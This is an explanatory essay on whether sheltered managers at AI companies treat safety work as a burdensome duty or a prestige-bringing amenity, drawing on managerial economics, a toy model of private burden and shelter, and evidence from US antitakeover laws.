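# Whether AI safety work is an effortful duty or a managerial amenity

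## What is the disagreement about managers and safety work?

The managers of a large company spend money that mostly belongs to other people. Economists have argued since the 1930s about what managers do when nobody presses them hard. Some expect them to take things easy, putting off hard decisions and avoiding quarrels. Others expect them to stay busy with projects that they care about but the owners would not have chosen. The argument developed around monopolies and public utilities, but it also applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because their managers decide how much work goes into keeping AI systems from doing harm.

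Safety work could be an effortful duty, meaning that the effort and conflict it involves outweigh the personal satisfaction the manager gets from it. A manager under little pressure would then neglect it. Or it could be a managerial amenity, something that the manager enjoys or gains standing from and the firm pays for, like a corporate art collection. In that case, less pressure would lead the manager to do more of it.

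### Managers, owners and the pressures between them

Shareholders own a listed company but seldom run it. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means asked, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, whether it was justifiable to assume that the people in control would serve the stockholders. Oliver Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, recalls that he took their question seriously in his 1964 doctoral thesis. He assumed that managers often had effective control and that they maximised their own utility, the economist's word for whatever a person prefers to have more of. Profit was one of several things that contributed to it.

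A chief executive's choices can depend on how much of the company she owns. Suppose a company jet costs $10 million a year and saves the company $5 million in executives' time, and she values the comfort at $3 million. If she owned the whole company, she would refuse the jet, because she would lose $5 million to gain $3 million. If she owned a tenth of the shares, she would order it, because her share of the loss would be only $500,000 and she would keep all the comfort. The same reasoning applies to unpleasant tasks. Suppose a bitter renegotiation with a supplier would add $5 million to profit, and she would give $1 million to avoid it. She would renegotiate if she were the sole owner, but with a tenth of the shares she would gain only $500,000, so she would put it off.

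Several pressures normally keep managers' decisions closer to what owners want. Owners can vote against directors or sell their shares. The board hires the chief executive, sets her pay and can dismiss her. Takeover bidders look for firms that earn less than they could, buy the shares cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the improvement. Competitors take customers from a firm whose costs rise.

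Managers are sheltered when any of these pressures is weak, so there are several kinds of shelter. A founder whose special shares carry most of the votes is sheltered from outside shareholders, and a chief executive who picked her own directors is sheltered from the board. Laws or company charters that block hostile bids shelter managers from bidders, and a market with two or three sellers gives them some shelter from competitors. Managers can have one kind of shelter without another. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) explains that, on the standard assumption that people pursue wealth, control of a monopoly will pass to whoever can run it most profitably, as long as investors can freely buy and sell it. In that case, a lack of competitors would not by itself make management lazier.

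Williamson had less faith in these checks. He saw many limits to competition in the capital market, and he thought competition for customers was weak in industries with a dominant firm. He later gave more importance to internal organisation, after reading the historian Alfred Chandler on how American corporations split into semi-autonomous divisions under a general office. The general office monitors the divisions and moves cash towards better uses. It can discipline the head of a division but can do much less about the chief executive, who runs the office.

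Even weakly supervised managers must earn a minimum profit. In Williamson's model, as Koutsoyiannis (1975) summarises it in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, shareholders and the financial market require this profit for dividends, and managers who miss it risk their jobs. Slack is the room that shelter gives managers to depart from what owners want. How much they can do with it depends partly on rents, which are profits above what a firm needs to stay in business and usually come from market power. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* counts a normal profit as part of the price at which a competitive firm will supply its goods, and rents are the profit beyond that. If a firm has inattentive owners but no rents, its managers have little to spend unless investors keep covering its losses.

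Owners' interests also differ from what is safe. The owners of an AI company lose money if its system causes a disaster, so they want some safety work. But they can lose no more than they invested, and other people would bear much of the harm. A manager with slack may do less or more safety work than the owners want, and even doing more may not be enough for everyone else.

### Hicks and the quiet life

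One side of the argument takes its name from a phrase by the British economist John Hicks, who wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." The line appeared in his survey of the theory of monopoly, published in *Econometrica* in January 1935. Creedy (2013), in *John Richard Hicks*, lists the theory among the subjects Hicks surveyed in the mid-1930s.

People usually quote the sentence alone, but in the original it concludes a rather technical point. Marshall had taken the obvious interest of a monopoly's owner to be the greatest possible total net revenue, and Hicks noticed that profit often changes very little on either side of its peak. Suppose a seller's units cost $20 each to make, and the price of each unit is $100 minus $1 for every unit sold. Selling *Q* units earns a profit of (80 − *Q*) × *Q* dollars, which peaks at $1,600 when *Q* is 40. Selling 36 units, a tenth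 fewer, still earns $1,584, which is one per cent less.

Hicks thought that the "subjective costs" of getting closer to the peak might well outweigh such a small gain. He added that people in monopolistic positions are often those for whom such costs rise sharply. Pradhan and Ray (2016), in *Rational Inefficiency*, read him as adding pain and discomfort to the usual calculation of revenue and cost. They also point out that he never analysed these subjective gains and losses in detail.

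Hicks's original claim is narrower than people usually take it to be. He was writing about small departures from the most profitable output, whereas a badly tested AI system could cost its maker far more than one per cent of profit. His monopolist could also be an owner, giving up his own money for his own peace. Applying the idea to hired managers also requires assuming that the owners or the board will tolerate the lost profit. With that assumption, the remark becomes the quiet-life hypothesis, the claim that sheltered managers avoid effort, conflict and difficult decisions.

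The usual explanation for why competition makes people work harder is that rivals have to try harder than a monopolist does. In *The Effect of Numbers upon Competitive Effort*, Simon and Rashid complain that economists would never accept such a vague explanation of prices. Their own model starts from the idea that the more wealth a person has, the larger the reward it takes to draw out another unit of effort. In this model, two sellers who share a market make more effort in total than a lone seller would, but each makes less, which does not quite match the usual explanation.

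### Spending the slack instead

Alchian and Kessel noticed that Hicks's conclusion does not follow from the theory in his paper, because a person who cares only about profit has no use for a quiet life. They proposed treating managers as people who want many things, including money, esteem, friends and ease, and then applying the ordinary economic rule that people take more of a thing when they have to give up less to get it.

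Alchian and Kessel argued that a ceiling on profit makes such amenities cheap inside a monopoly. The regulator of an American public utility typically allowed its owners a return of about 6 per cent. The owners could not take more than that as profit, so spending the excess inside the company cost them nothing. Alchian and Kessel argued that large firms without a regulator, such as General Motors, behaved similarly because conspicuous profits invite antitrust action.

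They expected managers to buy comforts such as thick rugs and large expense accounts. But they also expected a utility's managers to give more of their working time to civic programmes, to enjoy the prestige of the "statesman-businessman", and to make larger company gifts to education, science and charity. They said that managers in competitive firms care about these causes just as much, but that the gifts cost a monopolist less.

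Alchian and Kessel acknowledged that their argument applies only while the firm is earning its permitted maximum. Below that, any extravagance reduces the owners' income, so managers become thrifty again. Alchian and Kessel also could not derive the same behaviour from scattered share ownership, which was Williamson's starting point. Discretion theory, the claim that sheltered managers spend the firm's resources on things they value themselves, therefore has two separate foundations, capped profits and weak owners. For an AI company with no cap on its profits, the argument has to rest on weak owners, unless the managers fear that high earnings will prompt regulators to act against them.

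The two theories overlap more than they seem to. Alchian and Kessel include ease and shorter hours among the things people want, so a quiet life is one more amenity a manager can choose. The word "slack" is also used in both senses. Simon and Rashid use it to mean the opposite of effort, while Pradhan and Ray describe work that treats it as a kind of fringe benefit. The remaining disagreement is about what managers mostly do with their discretion, and for AI the answer depends on which safety work they face.

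### Safety engineering and safety commitments

Safety engineering means testing, isolating, monitoring and repairing systems, and delaying them when the results require it. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, wants to know whether a new model can break into computers. Its engineers will give the model hacking tools and a practice target, but first they have to make sure the model can reach only that target. They close every route to the internet, remove working passwords from the test machines, and look for shared servers that connect to the company's own network. Then somebody has to attack the enclosure to find what they missed, and somebody has to watch while the test runs. This work slows the test, and outsiders see nothing when it goes well.

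Safety commitments are the policies, pledges, letters and reports that a company publishes. A typical safety policy lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it promises to have in place before a release. Writing a good one takes thought and some internal argument, but journalists, legislators and job applicants can read it the day it appears, so the executive who signed it gets credit before anyone has run a test.

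Both activities can be real work. A strict policy can oblige a company to do engineering that it would otherwise skip, and outsiders often have little else to hold the company to. The two activities differ in when the manager gets credit and how much trouble it takes to earn it.

Some acts are both visible and costly. If a company cancels a release because the tests went badly, it gives up the sales, and the public may hear of it within hours. The cancellation is safety engineering because it acts on test results, but it can also win the chief executive as much praise as any pledge. This makes it hard to use as evidence for either theory. She may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, such as a disappointing product, that she prefers to describe as caution.

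### What effort means for an executive

Engineers configure the test servers, and for a company with money the obvious response to a safety problem is to hire more engineers. The chief executive still has to supervise, which means asking whether anyone checked that the servers were isolated, reading the answer, and asking again if it is vague. She has to listen to unwelcome findings from people who may be wrong and whose caution will cost her a quarter's sales. Sometimes she has to refuse a launch in front of colleagues who have spent a year on the product and investors who have already heard the date.

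Simon and Rashid extend the idea of effort to include time and managerial attention, and they distinguish it from a firm's other inputs. A firm can usually buy more of those inputs at a steady or falling price. Effort comes from one person's limited supply, and each further unit is harder for that person to give. A firm can use its rents to hire a hundred safety engineers, but not to give its chief executive more time to listen to them.

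Alchian and Kessel expected sheltered managers to seek comforts, such as surrounding themselves with pleasant people "who never say anything annoying" and adopting expensive procedures that spare executives wear and tear. A good safety tester has to say annoying things. But a large safety department can be one of those expensive procedures if its reports stop two levels below the person who decides on the launch, so a company can have a big safety budget while its executives put in very little effort.

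Executives' tastes differ. One who lies awake worrying about the harm her product might do may be relieved to order another month of tests, and for her some safety engineering is close to an amenity. Another may dread every public statement. How often each kind of person ends up running an AI company is an empirical question that neither theory answers.

Both theories could be right about the same executive. If she faces less competition, she may publish a longer safety policy, endow a research institute, and miss the meeting at which the testers ask for more time. The weaker competition would then have increased safety commitments while reducing safety engineering. An outsider who counted policies would record an improvement, because tests that nobody ran leave no public trace. People who want fewer and richer AI companies, in the hope of a calmer race, are counting on managers to use their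 slack for testing and delay, when they could use it for reputation or rest.

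## How does each theory predict that shelter changes safety work?

In the early 1960s, Williamson formalized discretion theory by adding the manager's tastes to economists' model of the firm. Hicks did not formalize the quiet-life hypothesis, so Williamson's model is the natural place to start. But because it has no term for effort, it can describe only the safety work that a manager likes. A model that covers both theories has to let the same manager enjoy one activity and dislike another.

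### Williamson's model

Williamson published the model in a 1963 article and a 1964 book. *Managerial Discretion Models* (Williamson, 1972), a reprinted chapter of the book, states its aim as making the idea of "expense preference" explicit. A manager with an expense preference likes certain kinds of spending for their own sake, apart from any revenue they bring in. Gropper and Oswald (1996), in *Regulation, deregulation and managerial behaviour*, list staff, salaries and benefits, and other perquisites as the usual objects of this preference.

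In the model, the manager's utility depends on how much the firm spends on staff, perks and discretionary investment. A bigger staff gives her status and promotions to hand out. Perks are comforts and extra pay that the firm could withdraw without losing her. (Williamson called these "slack", a narrower sense of the word than general room for discretion.) Discretionary investment goes to projects she favours but the firm does not need. She can spend as much as she likes on all three, provided the remaining profit reaches the minimum that shareholders and lenders will accept.

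Suppose a firm could earn $100 million before tax. The manager hires extra staff who cost $15 million and bring in only $9 million, so profit falls to $94 million. Another $4 million goes on perks, so she reports a profit of $90 million. Tax at 30 per cent is $27 million, which leaves $63 million. If the shareholders insist on $50 million, she has $13 million for projects she chooses.

The manager's liking for staff affects how she runs the firm, including what it sells and at what price, rather than leading her to maximize profit and then take some of the proceeds. Her departure from maximum profit would therefore show up in ordinary business decisions as well as in the expense accounts.

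The model also predicts that taxes affect how many staff she employs. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the $6 million she loses on surplus staff takes $4.2 million from her discretionary fund, but at 50 per cent it takes only $3 million. A higher tax on profits therefore makes surplus staff cheaper for her, although it also leaves her with less to spend overall. A fixed levy of $10 million would leave her with less to spend without changing the price of staff, so she would probably cut some staff. A profit-maximising firm would employ the same staff in each case, because neither the tax nor the levy changes which choice is most profitable.

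This model could represent AI safety work as a large safety department or a research institute that the chief executive has always wanted to fund. It would then predict that both grow in good years and shrink when profit approaches the minimum, even if the dangers have not changed. The model does not cover the chief executive's own effort, such as reading a test report and sending it back because it is vague.

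Williamson recalled that some of his data seemed to support the model, and he applied it to defence contracting in 1967. Economists later tested it on banks. According to Gropper and Hudson (2003), Edwards found in 1977 that banks in less competitive markets showed more expense preference. Researchers generally looked for this preference in a bank's number of employees, its spending on them, and the cost of its premises.

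Such measures can mislead because a firm may employ more people when its work requires more people. *Testing for expense preference behavior* (1989) examines American savings and loan associations, some owned by shareholders and some by their customers. The two kinds had different cost structures, contrary to what the usual test assumed, and a more general test did not support the earlier conclusions about managers' preferences. Counting the safety staff at AI companies would raise the same problem, since a company with twice as many might have a chief executive who enjoys having them, or it might have a more dangerous product.

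### Owners who enjoy what the company makes

Williamson's manager can overspend because the shareholders are too weak to stop her, but *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (Demsetz and Lehn, 1985) describes amenities at companies with strong owners. Most large shareholders do best if the company maximises its value and they spend their returns elsewhere. But dividends can't easily buy a World Series win or influence over public opinion, so a person who wants either may do better by controlling a baseball club or a newspaper, even at some cost in profit. Demsetz and Lehn called this the amenity potential of a firm's output, and they expected people to hold such firms in large blocks of shares.

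They examined 511 large American corporations. After allowing for size, risk and regulation, they found that the five largest shareholders of a media company together held about 13 percentage points more of its shares than the five largest shareholders of other companies did. Families and individuals accounted for nearly all of the difference. Among institutional investors, such as pension funds, the gap was 1.4 points and statistically insignificant, as we would expect if the attraction is a matter of personal taste. Professional sports clubs had an average of 1.97 owners who were general partners or held at least a tenth of the shares, compared with 0.43 in the main sample. Part of that gap is explained by the clubs being much smaller companies.

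Demsetz and Lehn called the amenity explanation "more speculative" than their others, and they had no measure of amenity potential beyond a shared impression that sport and media have a lot of it. The idea still lasted, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (2024) says that legal scholars have often cited the media as a leading example.

An AI company could plausibly belong on the list. A founder who believes that AI will change the world, and wants to influence how, has a reason to keep voting control that has little to do with dividends. If she spends heavily on safety, Demsetz and Lehn would not call it a failure of control, because she is a controlling owner getting what she wants. The other shareholders still bear part of the cost. Discretion theory therefore applies to her too, because her special shares shelter her from those shareholders, much as scattered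 ownership shelters a hired manager.

The founder of an AI company may not care about safety. Kovvali (2026), writing about companies that people own as trophies, argues that nonfinancial motives can lead a firm to pursue valuable social goals, but can also free it to act bizarrely or destructively if its owners care only about their standing within an unusual group. The founder's peers might admire caution, or they might admire whoever builds the most powerful system first. In the second case, the amenity would be speed, and shelter from outside shareholders would make the company less safe.

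### Tasks that nobody can measure

Safety engineering is harder to observe than most company work, and this affects how much of it people do even if they have nothing against it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

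The algebra partly supports both sides. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and *B*₂ the value of a little more on creative thinking. Let *k* be how much effort teachers take from creative thinking for each unit they add to basic skills. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the best rate of bonus is *B*₁ − *kB*₂. With values of 3 and 5, and *k* equal to 0.4, the bonus should be 1. An employer who ignored creative thinking would set it at 3. If *k* were above 0.6, the best bonus would be negative, and the school would do better to pay no bonus than a positive one. When teachers dislike risk, errors in the test further reduce the size of the best bonus.

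Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job without any attention to detail is worthless to her. He is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them, so he will divide them as she asks. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, he will put all his effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

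At an AI company, launch dates, revenue and the number of safety documents on the website are easy to measure. It is much harder to find out whether anyone properly isolated the test servers. A strong reward for launches would draw attention away from the servers, and so would a strong reward for publishing safety documents, if the same people do both jobs. An outside group that ranks companies by their written policies could therefore unintentionally reduce the amount of testing.

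This also complicates the quiet-life hypothesis. If investors stop pressing for quick launches, the reward for the measured task weakens, and a manager might give more time to the unmeasured one. But the contractor divided his time well because the homeowner told him what she wanted and he had no reason to refuse. The argument for weaker incentives therefore applies better to an engineer with an attentive boss than to a chief executive with scattered shareholders and a friendly board, who may have nobody giving such instructions.

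Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that do not require measuring the work. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, then pay bonuses only in the first job. An AI company could keep its testers on flat salaries and out of the launch team. The employer can also restrict competing activities, and has most reason to do so when the main work is hard to assess. A board that cannot tell how well its chief executive supervises testing might limit her outside speaking engagements. Separating the jobs would not solve the problem of how she divides her own attention, because she still decides on the launch.

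### A model with a private burden

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers enjoy work up to a point and need rewards only to do more than that. The model below adds shelter to this idea. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real company.

A manager chooses an amount *x* of some safety activity. The firm gains *B*(*x*) from it, for example through fewer accidents, and each unit costs the firm *c* in money. The private burden, *n*, is the effort and conflict each unit involves for the manager, minus any enjoyment or standing she gets from it. It is positive for an effortful duty and negative for an amenity. The manager gives the firm's profit a weight *s*, which is high if she owns many shares or could easily lose her job, and lower if she is sheltered. *Expense Preference and Managerial Control* (Hannan and Mavinga, 1980) similarly includes the owners'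 degree of control in a model of how much bank managers spend.

The manager picks the *x* that maximises

*s*[*B*(*x*) − *cx*] − *nx*.

She keeps adding units until the last one is worth exactly what it costs her. Writing *B*′(*x*) for the benefit of one more unit to the firm, she stops where *s*[*B*′(*x*) − *c*] = *n*, or

*B*′(*x*) = *c* + *n*/*s*.

The owners would want her to stop where *B*′(*x*) = *c*, but she acts as if the cost were *c* + *n*/*s*. Shelter lowers *s*, which makes the error *n*/*s* larger. This raises the cost she perceives if *n* is positive, so she does less of the activity, and lowers it if *n* is negative, so she does more. The quiet-life hypothesis and discretion theory use the same equation but differ on the sign of *n*.

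Now let *B*(*x*) be 10 ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit then brings a benefit of 10/*x*, so each unit helps less than the one before. If *c* is 2, the owners want 5 units. Suppose safety engineering has a private burden of 1 and safety commitments have a private burden of −0.5.

| | Engineering (*n* = 1) | Commitments (*n* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the owners want (*c* = 2) | 5 | 5 |
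| Manager under more pressure (*s* = 1) | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Sheltered manager (*s* = 0.5) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Sheltered manager with cheaper money (*s* = 0.5, *c* = 1.5) | 2.86 | 20 |

When *s* falls from 1 to 0.5, engineering drops by a quarter and commitments rise by half. Even the manager under more pressure does not do exactly what the owners want, because she still bears the burden or gets the enjoyment herself. With *s* at 10, she would choose about 4.8 units of engineering and 5.1 of commitments.

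The departures reduce the owners' net gain, which is 6.1 from five units of either activity. The sheltered manager's 2.5 units of engineering earn them 4.2, and her 10 units of commitments earn them 3.0. These losses are much bigger than the one per cent Hicks had in mind, so the manager needs considerable shelter to depart this far. Williamson's minimum profit would limit her. If the owners insisted on a net gain of at least 4 from commitments, she would have to stop just short of 9 units.

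### Adding rents

Weak competition can also bring rents, and a firm with plenty of its own cash does not need expensive outside funding. In the last row of the table, this lowers the cost of each unit from 2 to 1.5. The sheltered manager's engineering rises from 2.5 to 2.86, still less than she did under more pressure, and her commitments double to 20.

Engineering has recovered, but the owners now want 6.67 units because the cost is lower, so the shortfall has grown from 2.5 to 3.8. The 20 units of commitments cost the firm 30 and bring in slightly less than that, so she can keep them only if profits from the rest of the business cover the difference. When the rents arrived, spending on engineering would fall from 5 to 4.3, but total spending on safety work would rise from 25 to about 34, so an observer who looked only at the total might conclude that shelter had been good for safety.

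Competition can also affect the other terms. If a bad decision no longer threatens the company's survival, *s* falls. The benefit *B* could rise or fall, because a company with little competition has more future profit to lose in a disaster, but its unhappy customers have fewer places to go. Shelter from shareholders works mainly through *s*, so its effects are easier to interpret.

### What society would want

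Safety work also benefits outsiders, because an accident would harm them too. If they gain as much from each unit as the firm does, the total benefit is 20 ln *x*. At a cost of 2 per unit, the best amount for society is then 10 units, twice the five that the owners want.

The sheltered manager happens to supply exactly as many commitments as society wants. This is more than the owners want, so they would be right to say that she is wasting their money. She supplies only 2.5 units of engineering, which is half of what the owners want and a quarter of what society wants. If rents then raise commitments to 20, that is more than even society wants.

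This calculation assumes that commitments protect outsiders as effectively as engineering does. If nobody follows a well-written policy, the public gains nothing from it, and the manager's 10 units are wasted for everyone except her. Without some evidence about what an activity does, the fact that it is too much for the owners is therefore a poor guide to whether the public benefits.

### Limits of the model

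The equation works only if *c* + *n*/*s* is positive. With *c* at 2 and a private burden of −0.5, *s* has to stay above 0.25. At 0.26 the manager would want 130 units, and at 0.25 there would be no limit at all. Real managers would reach other limits long before that, including the minimum profit and limited time, so the example is most useful for modest changes in shelter.

A constant private burden is also unrealistic. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers like their work only up to a point. Similarly, a chief executive may enjoy announcing her first safety policy but be tired of the subject by the fifth. The model also treats each activity separately, so it leaves out Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern that one activity can crowd out another. Twenty units of commitments would probably take time from engineering, so the figure of 2.86 may be too high.

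It also leaves out the effect of wealth. In Williamson's model, a fixed levy makes the manager poorer, so she cuts back on safety work, but here the levy would change nothing because it does not affect the price of an extra unit. If managers cut safety departments in bad years and rebuild them in good ones, even though the return from safety work has not changed, Williamson's version is closer to the truth.

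The most important limitation is that the example assumes, rather than shows, that engineering has a positive burden and commitments a negative one. This seems likely for many executives, but if a leader cares about engineering for its own sake, her *n* for it might be −0.5, and shelter would then raise her engineering from 6.67 to 10. People who expect shelter to make AI companies safer are usually thinking of such leaders. They need to show that these leaders are common, or that companies can reliably choose them.

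### Perhaps safety simply pays

An AI company could do safety work for profit, even if its manager has no feelings about safety. Business customers may refuse to buy a system that leaks their data. Researchers may accept lower pay at a company whose conduct they approve of. A company that expects courts to hold it liable for accidents also has a reason to prevent them.

In the model, this explanation sets *n* at zero. Models of AI safety investment by profit-maximising firms start from the same assumption. With *n* at zero, the manager chooses 5 units whatever the value of *s*, so shelter by itself makes no difference. The amount of safety work changes only if *B* or *c* changes. If a new liability law raised the benefit from 10 ln *x* to 15 ln *x*, the profit-maximising company would go from 5 units to 7.5.

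Nearly everyone else would do the same, at least in proportion. The sheltered manager who dislikes engineering would go from 2.5 units to 3.75, and the one who enjoys commitments from 10 to 15. An increase after a new law shows that incentives matter, but it is weak evidence about what managers do with their slack.

Companies' own explanations do not show which theory is right either. In 1984 Dow Jones, which published *The Wall Street Journal*, tried to issue new shares with ten votes each. Its chairman said the aim was to keep the newspaper under the "quasi public trust philosophy" of the family that owned 56 per cent of the company. Demsetz and Lehn took this as support for the amenity explanation, but the chairman also said that the newspaper's independence had been crucial to its growth and financial success. Similarly, an AI executive might describe safety as both a duty to humanity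 and a commercial advantage. She might well believe both, and outsiders could not tell from her statement which theory explained her company's safety work.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Evidence from an event that changes only one thing can separate the three explanations. The table shows what the quiet-life hypothesis predicts for testing, what discretion theory predicts for a leader's favourite safety projects, and what to expect for safety work that a company does because it is profitable.

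| Event | Quiet life | Discretion | Safety pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners lose the power to dismiss the manager | Testing falls | Favourite projects grow | No change |
| A company with ample cash gets a windfall unrelated to safety | Testing falls or stays flat | Favourite projects grow | No change |
| An outside firm takes over the chasing and arguing | Testing rises | Little change | Little change |
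| The company has to keep its safety work confidential | Little change | Projects done for standing shrink | Work meant to impress customers and recruits shrinks |
| A new leader with different tastes takes over the same business | Little change, if most leaders dislike the work | The projects change with the leader | No change |
| The company unexpectedly binds itself to do more of the work | Share price rises | Share price falls | Share price barely moves |

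The last row follows from where each manager starts. A manager who does too little testing can raise profit by doing more, while one who already spends too much on favourite projects would lower profit by spending more on them. At the profit-maximising amount, a small change in either direction barely affects profit. Investors may still misjudge the value of safety work or may not believe the promise.

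A leader's departure can provide similar evidence. Demsetz and Lehn report that Disney's share price rose by 25 per cent shortly after Walt Disney died, apparently because investors had disliked his policy of keeping many Disney films off television. Gulf and Western's share price rose by 42 per cent and Chock Full O'Nuts's by 22 per cent after the deaths of their dominant owner-managers, who had used the companies to hold shares in other firms and real estate. Demsetz and Lehn offered these as ad hoc examples, and three companies chosen after the fact are not a test. Still, if the leader of an AI company left and her successor promptly closed the safety institute, with no change in customers or law, it would be hard to maintain that the institute had paid for itself.

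The confidentiality row could also mislead. If a project continues after the company can no longer talk about it, that counts against reputation as the motive but not against amenities in general. A chief executive who does safety work to earn her own engineers' respect would keep going after publication stopped, because they can still see what she does. One who privately enjoys the work would also keep going.

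The first row would provide the most direct evidence on shelter, but it is also the easiest to misread. Simply comparing companies with strong and weak owners would not isolate the effect of shelter, because people choose how to own companies. As they expected, Demsetz and Lehn found no significant relationship between the concentration of ownership and accounting profit. Shareholders who spread their holdings know they are giving up some control, so they presumably get something in return, such as cheaper capital. Similarly, investors who let a founder keep most of the votes may have done so because she was unusually careful, or because the company was so promising that they would accept any terms. Either way, the difference between her safety record and another company's would partly reflect their choice. A researcher therefore needs an event that changed the owners' power and that neither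 the owners nor the manager chose.

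## What have managers done when owners could not easily replace them?

In the 1980s many American companies faced hostile takeover bids, and state legislatures responded with antitakeover laws that made such bids harder. Each law gave managers at many companies more protection from takeovers at once, and most of those companies had done nothing to bring it about. Economists have since used these laws to study how managers behave when they are better protected.

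### How a state law became an experiment

The toughest of these laws, business combination laws, applied to bidders who bought more than a set share of a company without first getting the board's consent. Such a bidder could not merge with the company or sell its assets for the next three to five years. Many bidders of the 1980s borrowed most of the purchase price and planned to repay it by selling parts of the company, so the wait made their bids hard to finance. Thirty states passed such laws between 1985 and 1991.

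*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used state takeover laws to study American manufacturers. The method relies on the fact that a company chooses the state in which it incorporates, often Delaware, and that state's takeover law covers it wherever its factories are. Delaware passed its law in 1988, while California had none. If a Delaware corporation and a California corporation each owned a factory in New York, a recession there would hurt both factories, but the Delaware law would protect only the first factory's managers.

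Suppose hourly pay in both factories starts at $10. A few years after the law, it is $10.50 in the Delaware company's factory and $10.37 in the other. Assuming pay in the Delaware company's factory would also have risen by 37 cents without the law, the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 13 cents. Economists call this comparison of changes difference-in-differences.

That assumption would fail if legislators had acted because the companies they protected were already in trouble. Bertrand and Mullainathan respond by citing the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who found that a single company often got the law passed. The insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's law, and people called Arizona's the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had all but written it. Most other companies incorporated in those states received the protection almost by accident.

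### Higher pay and fewer changes

Bertrand and Mullainathan used census records to follow the individual factories of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995. They took the figures for office workers from a separate census of head offices and other administrative sites. The table gives their main estimates.

| Outcome | Usual level | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers' hourly pay | $7.60 | Up 1.3% |
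| Office workers' pay | | Up about 4% |
| Number of staff per office | | Up about 9–12% |
| Chance that the company closes or sells a factory in a given year | 9% | Down 2.5 points |
| Chance that a factory is new to the company in a given year | 6.5% | Down 1.9 points |
| Investment in existing factories | | No clear change |
| Size of the company | | No clear change |
| Factory's productivity rank in its industry, out of 100 | | Down 1.3 places |
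| Return on capital | 21% | Down 0.8 points |

Factory closures and openings both fell by more than a quarter. These changes roughly cancelled out, so companies stayed the same size but their factories grew older. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager preferred a quiet life, because they had expected empire-building managers to use their new safety from bidders to expand. Closing a factory can mean laying people off and facing down a union, while opening one means finding a good project, learning a new business and perhaps upsetting the balance of power among executives.

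The lost profit is larger than the one per cent in Hicks's argument, since a fall of 0.8 points in a return of 21 per cent is a loss of nearly 4 per cent. Productivity was 1.8 places lower a year after the law and 2.2 places lower from the second year on, so a brief period of adjustment is unlikely to explain the decline.

A few of the estimates are fragile. The fall in return on capital nearly disappears when the analysis allows good and bad years to differ between large and small factories. The rise in factory pay shrinks to 0.6 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance, when the comparison includes only states that eventually passed a law. In the year before a law, the companies it would soon cover were opening factories at an unusually high rate, so something else may already have been changing. The fall in closures held up in every check.

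### Did managers want peace or were they being generous?

Higher pay fits either theory. Good wages make strikes and resignations less likely, so a manager has less arguing and recruiting to do. She may also pay more because she likes the people she works with or enjoys the prestige of employing good ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention all these motives without choosing between them, because in each case the manager wants higher wages than the owners do. In an earlier study of whole companies, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, they found that annual pay rose by 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500 per worker, after the laws.

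Pay rose about three times as much in the offices, among people whom executives were more likely to meet, as in the factories. If managers had mainly feared strikes, we would expect larger raises in the factories, where unions were usually stronger. The offices also took on more staff, as Williamson's model predicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the only active empire building they found. They also report that chief executives' own pay went up, especially where no large shareholder sat on the board. But the office figures come from only four separate years and do not show where each office was, so a local boom could have affected them.

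A kind manager might also keep an old factory open to protect its workers. Kindness seems a worse explanation for the fall in openings, since new factories create jobs. But reluctance to close factories could have reduced both closures and openings, because a company with steady sales that keeps its old factories needs fewer new ones. Managers may have been reluctant because they cared about the workers or because they dreaded telling them their factory would close.

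Managers might also have been avoiding risk. Opening a factory is risky, and a manager whose career depends on one company has more to lose if it fails than a shareholder who owns stock in fifty. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some theories based on career worries make predictions similar to theirs. The difference matters for safety work because a manager who dislikes risk might insist on a difficult month of testing that a manager who dislikes effort would skip.

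Productivity fell after the laws and was lowest in the later years, which does count against the idea that higher pay was simply good business. Some economists had argued that protection from takeovers would let companies make credible promises to their workers, who would then put more into their jobs. That should have raised productivity, at least eventually.

### Competitors as a substitute for bidders

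Managers protected from takeovers may still face pressure from competitors. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) found that after the business combination laws passed, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition. They found no significant effect in competitive industries.

Giroud and Mueller then looked at how the money was lost. Investment did not change, which is evidence against empire building. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies all rose, but only where competition was weak. They took this as support for the quiet life hypothesis, since a manager who avoids conflict will bargain less hard with both suppliers and staff. But the higher overheads could equally be the surplus staff and comforts of Williamson's model, because cost figures alone do not show whether a manager wanted an expense or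 failed to resist it.

If these results are right, laws that protected managers from takeovers did most of their harm at companies that also faced little competition, and little harm elsewhere. A company whose owners cannot easily replace its managers might therefore be well run until its last serious competitor leaves the market.

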